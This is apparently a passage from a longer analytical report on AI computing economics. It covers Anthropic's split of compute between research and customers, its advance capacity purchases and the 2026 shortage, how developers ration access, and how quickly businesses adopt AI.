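If the estimates are right, about two-thirds of the computing went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing, gave a similar figure for the industry in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, citing reports that something like 60 percent goes to research and development.

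Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Forlini, it also has software, built over years, that assigns work to four kinds of chips at several cloud companies. Anthropic could therefore do much more work for customers without new construction, by using computing that now goes to research. Moving a quarter of the research computing to paying customers would let it do about 60 percent more work for them. Moving all of it would let it do about three and a half times as much as it does now, but experiments would stop and the next model would come later.

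Shifting computing from customers to research gains much less than the reverse. If Anthropic cut off every paying customer, its research computing would grow by only about 40 percent, and it would lose the revenue that pays for most of its chips. Freeing up chips would therefore be a fairly weak reason to withhold a superintelligent system from customers, though a developer that wanted the system for its own research would have other reasons.

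Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split of computing between research and customers. In September, it proposed computing allocation as one of three measurements to share with the public. So far it has reported how much of its research computing goes to safety, according to Mint. If developers regularly published the split, a sudden shift toward research could be an early sign that one of them was using a much stronger model internally.

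### Buying capacity before the demand exists

Anthropic has been buying much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how many customers it will have by then. It guessed too low for 2026. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because demand surged while the supply of chips stayed close to what it had ordered.

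Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that purchases and leases now total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware had earlier added up the individual deals and reached $782 billion to $807 billion, but that sum combines fixed minimums with upper limits and estimates. Some of the spending falls after 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

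Only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is less than twice Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter. Anthropic could buy more at short notice, but the total is still a poor guide to how many people it could serve in the year after a launch.

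Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much capacity, because the company could go bankrupt if demand fell short.

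This gives a developer good reason to order somewhat less than it hopes to need. The developer of a superintelligent system would have placed most of its orders before it knew how capable the system was. If the system turned out much better than expected, the shortage would be worst at launch.

Cash would help Anthropic outbid other companies for existing chips but wouldn't make new ones arrive much sooner. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for more than three years of computing at its third-quarter rate. It raised over $80 billion more in November.

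### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic was short of computing power by January 2025. Amodei said at Davos that month that a surge of users over the previous three months had pushed the company's resources to the limit, according to Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025).

The problem became much worse a year later. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply them about 80-fold in a year, while the company had planned for 10-fold growth. Those annual rates are equivalent to about threefold and 1.8-fold growth per quarter. Demand would have been nearly 70 percent above the plan after one quarter and almost three times the plan after two.

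Customers noticed the shortage in March, when heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said several weeks earlier that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Axios also reported outages. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

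In May, Anthropic signed the Colossus deal with SpaceX, a competitor, to relieve the shortage. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month, with capacity "ramping in May and June". The agreement came between five and nine weeks after the first widespread complaints, and most of the initial capacity should have been running after about three months. This was quick because the buildings and chips already existed and SpaceX was willing to give them up.

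That wasn't enough, and Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX through October, which brought the cost at full delivery to about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX should deliver the full capacity in December, nine months after the complaints began. From early 2027, either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. A developer that launched a superintelligent system on rented chips could lose them within three months if the owner wanted them for its own system.

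To get capacity quickly, Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the quarter's total computing bill at nearly $10 billion, so short-term commitments made up about half of it. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, although $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program also contributed to the loss.

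By autumn it was less clear that a lack of chips was holding Anthropic back. Revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would grow about 4.6 times in a year, well below the tenfold growth Anthropic had once planned for. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it has "consistently" had more demand than computing. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on disappointing models and a strong competitor, and expects growth to pick up again. Programmers still wanted more AI, though not necessarily from Anthropic. Daily use of OpenAI's Codex had risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

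### Price, waiting lists and usage limits

Suppose a developer has the 1,000 racks from the earlier example, which can complete 12,500 tasks a day when each task takes 1,000 long attempts. If a million people a day each want one task done, the developer has to turn most of them away.

It could raise the price until only 12,500 people a day were willing to pay. This would bring in the most money, and a company with an urgent problem could get an answer the same day. But the users would be mostly large companies and rich people, and the price might be far above the $1,000 computing cost of each task.

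It could instead keep the price low and put people in a queue. Someone who joined at the end of the first day would wait 79 days. After a week the wait would be about a year and a half, and it would keep growing until people stopped joining.

With a usage limit, each customer could have one task every 80 days. A million people could then try the system, but none could rely on it for daily work. Heim says developers currently prefer limits to higher prices, so that everybody gets some access. He expects prices to rise eventually if the shortage lasts.

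Developers can also serve more requests with the same chips by using less computing on each. ChatGPT has a setting that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a model that reasons for longer. Heim compares using the strongest model for everything to asking Einstein how to open a bottle of wine. Customers are less likely to notice this kind of rationing. Subscribers might nominally have access to a superintelligent system but get nearly all their answers from a weaker one.

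How developers ration use tends to depend on how customers pay. A subscriber who uses a $20 plan ten times as much as another costs the developer about ten times as much to serve but pays the same, so developers mostly limit subscriptions. A business that pays by the token covers the cost of whatever it uses. In a severe shortage, a developer would lose the least income by cutting off free users first, then restricting subscribers, and serving businesses for as long as it could.

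A company may also close one product to make room for another. OpenAI began shutting down Sora, its video generator, in spring 2026, when four million developers were using Codex each week. Scientific American treats the closure as a sign of the same pressure, though OpenAI could have had other reasons.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

According to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, the cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Prices for customers have also fallen, but more slowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47, so they explain little of the slowdown in growth.

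Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 percent less than Fable 5 on typical work. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency. The figures compare successive models on similar work, using tasks Anthropic chose.

Customers' bills can rise even when the price per token falls, because people give a better model longer tasks. If an agent uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat request, as the OpenRouter data suggested, the price per token has to fall by 93 percent for the agent's task to cost the same as the chat, though the task may be worth far more. Hindustan Times reports that companies have started to watch their AI spending more closely and set limits for their engineers, after a brief trend earlier in 2026 of using as many tokens as possible.

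For work that a model does well, tokens may not be the main expense. Even a million tokens, the most that GPT-5 used on METR's one-hour software tasks, would cost about $10 at the price used earlier. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour then spends 20 minutes checking the result, the total is about $43. Halving the checking time would save almost $17, compared with $5 from halving the token price. A superintelligent system with cheap tokens could therefore still be expensive to use if customers had to check everything it did.

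Prices probably have room to fall. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar its customers paid after the cost of serving them, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and partner fees. Most of that remaining money pays for research. A developer with spare chips and strong competitors could cut prices a lot before it lost money on each answer, but the only developer with a superintelligent system would have little reason to.

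### How fast people and firms adopt AI

By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its launch, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. Someone who asks for one recipe in a week counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, found that by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of consumer messages were unrelated to paid work.

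Official statistics suggest that firms are adopting AI much more slowly. The US Census Bureau continuously surveys about 1.2 million businesses through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Since late 2025 it has asked them whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 percent to 22 percent in the eight months to summer 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50 percent.

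Before the change in wording, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent of businesses answered yes in autumn 2025. A chart that joined the two series would show a sudden increase caused mostly by the new wording. The survey also gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a bank, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is probably higher than the share of firms that do. But the survey counts a firm as a user even if only one employee has used AI, to draft a single letter.

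*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The previous year's survey defined "scaling" as expanding the use of an agent in as little as one business function. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey surveys people online about their own organizations, and those most interested in AI may be more likely to answer. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. Neither source of bias would tend to hide a rise in profits, so the profit result is probably more reliable than the increase in scaling.

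Anthropic's accounts show how much its customers spend, which the surveys don't measure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year before. Once a firm starts using these models for work it can check, its use can grow very quickly.

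However, much of that growth came from programming, which is unusually easy to hand over to AI. Programmers can install new tools themselves and already have tests that show whether code works. A hospital that wants an agent to handle prescriptions has to connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for errors, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Its doctors may have used ChatGPT at home for years before any of that is finished.

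### Whether a superintelligent system would spread faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when firms rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work to match.

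They also argue that caution slows adoption most where errors are dangerous, and that this is usually sensible. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. On this view, people would still need time to find out how a more capable model behaves in each new setting.

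The opposing argument is that a superintelligent system, unlike electricity, could redesign a factory. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI that companies could take on like a remote employee. He thought that fitting today's weaker models into a business might take so long that many companies would wait for the remote worker and then adopt it suddenly. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that firms would adopt an AI system with the abilities of a human employee even faster than they hire people, since it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. He thinks people who blame slow diffusion for the limited use of current models are mostly making excuses for abilities the models lack.

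The flat profit figure fits both accounts. Models improved greatly between McKinsey's two surveys, so more companies should have benefited if ability were all that mattered. But models still fell short in Epoch AI's office tests in November, so companies may still have been doing most of the integration themselves. Slow adoption of models that can't do this work is weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt one that could.

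Anthropic's customer figures support the faster view, at least for software. Nine-fold growth in a year among existing customers would be surprising if every increase in use required a long reorganization. Distribution can also be quick. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose customers already had contracts and security approvals.

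Some of the delay in adoption has legal and human causes unrelated to the system's intelligence. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company warns investors that human reviewers may not keep pace with agents, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it or whether contracts that limit liability will hold up. A superintelligent system could write an excellent contract, but a court would still have to decide whether it was valid, and a customer who didn't trust the system couldn't rely on its assurances.

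Suppose a company needs a year to adopt a new system, with six months of technical work and six months of negotiation, security review and retraining. If the system did the technical work in a week, adoption would still take about half a year. The system might also speed up the remaining steps, by preparing evidence for the security review or teaching the staff, but only as far as the people involved let it. New companies could move faster because they have nothing to reorganize, and they might push older competitors to hurry. This would speed up adoption more in software or design than in hospitals and banks, where a new company needs a license before it can compete.

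The chips would stay in use even if most firms were slow to adopt the system. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in spring 2026, when fewer than a quarter of American businesses reported using any AI. The developer of a superintelligent system could likewise sell all of its first year's capacity to a few thousand customers while most companies were still deciding whether to try it.
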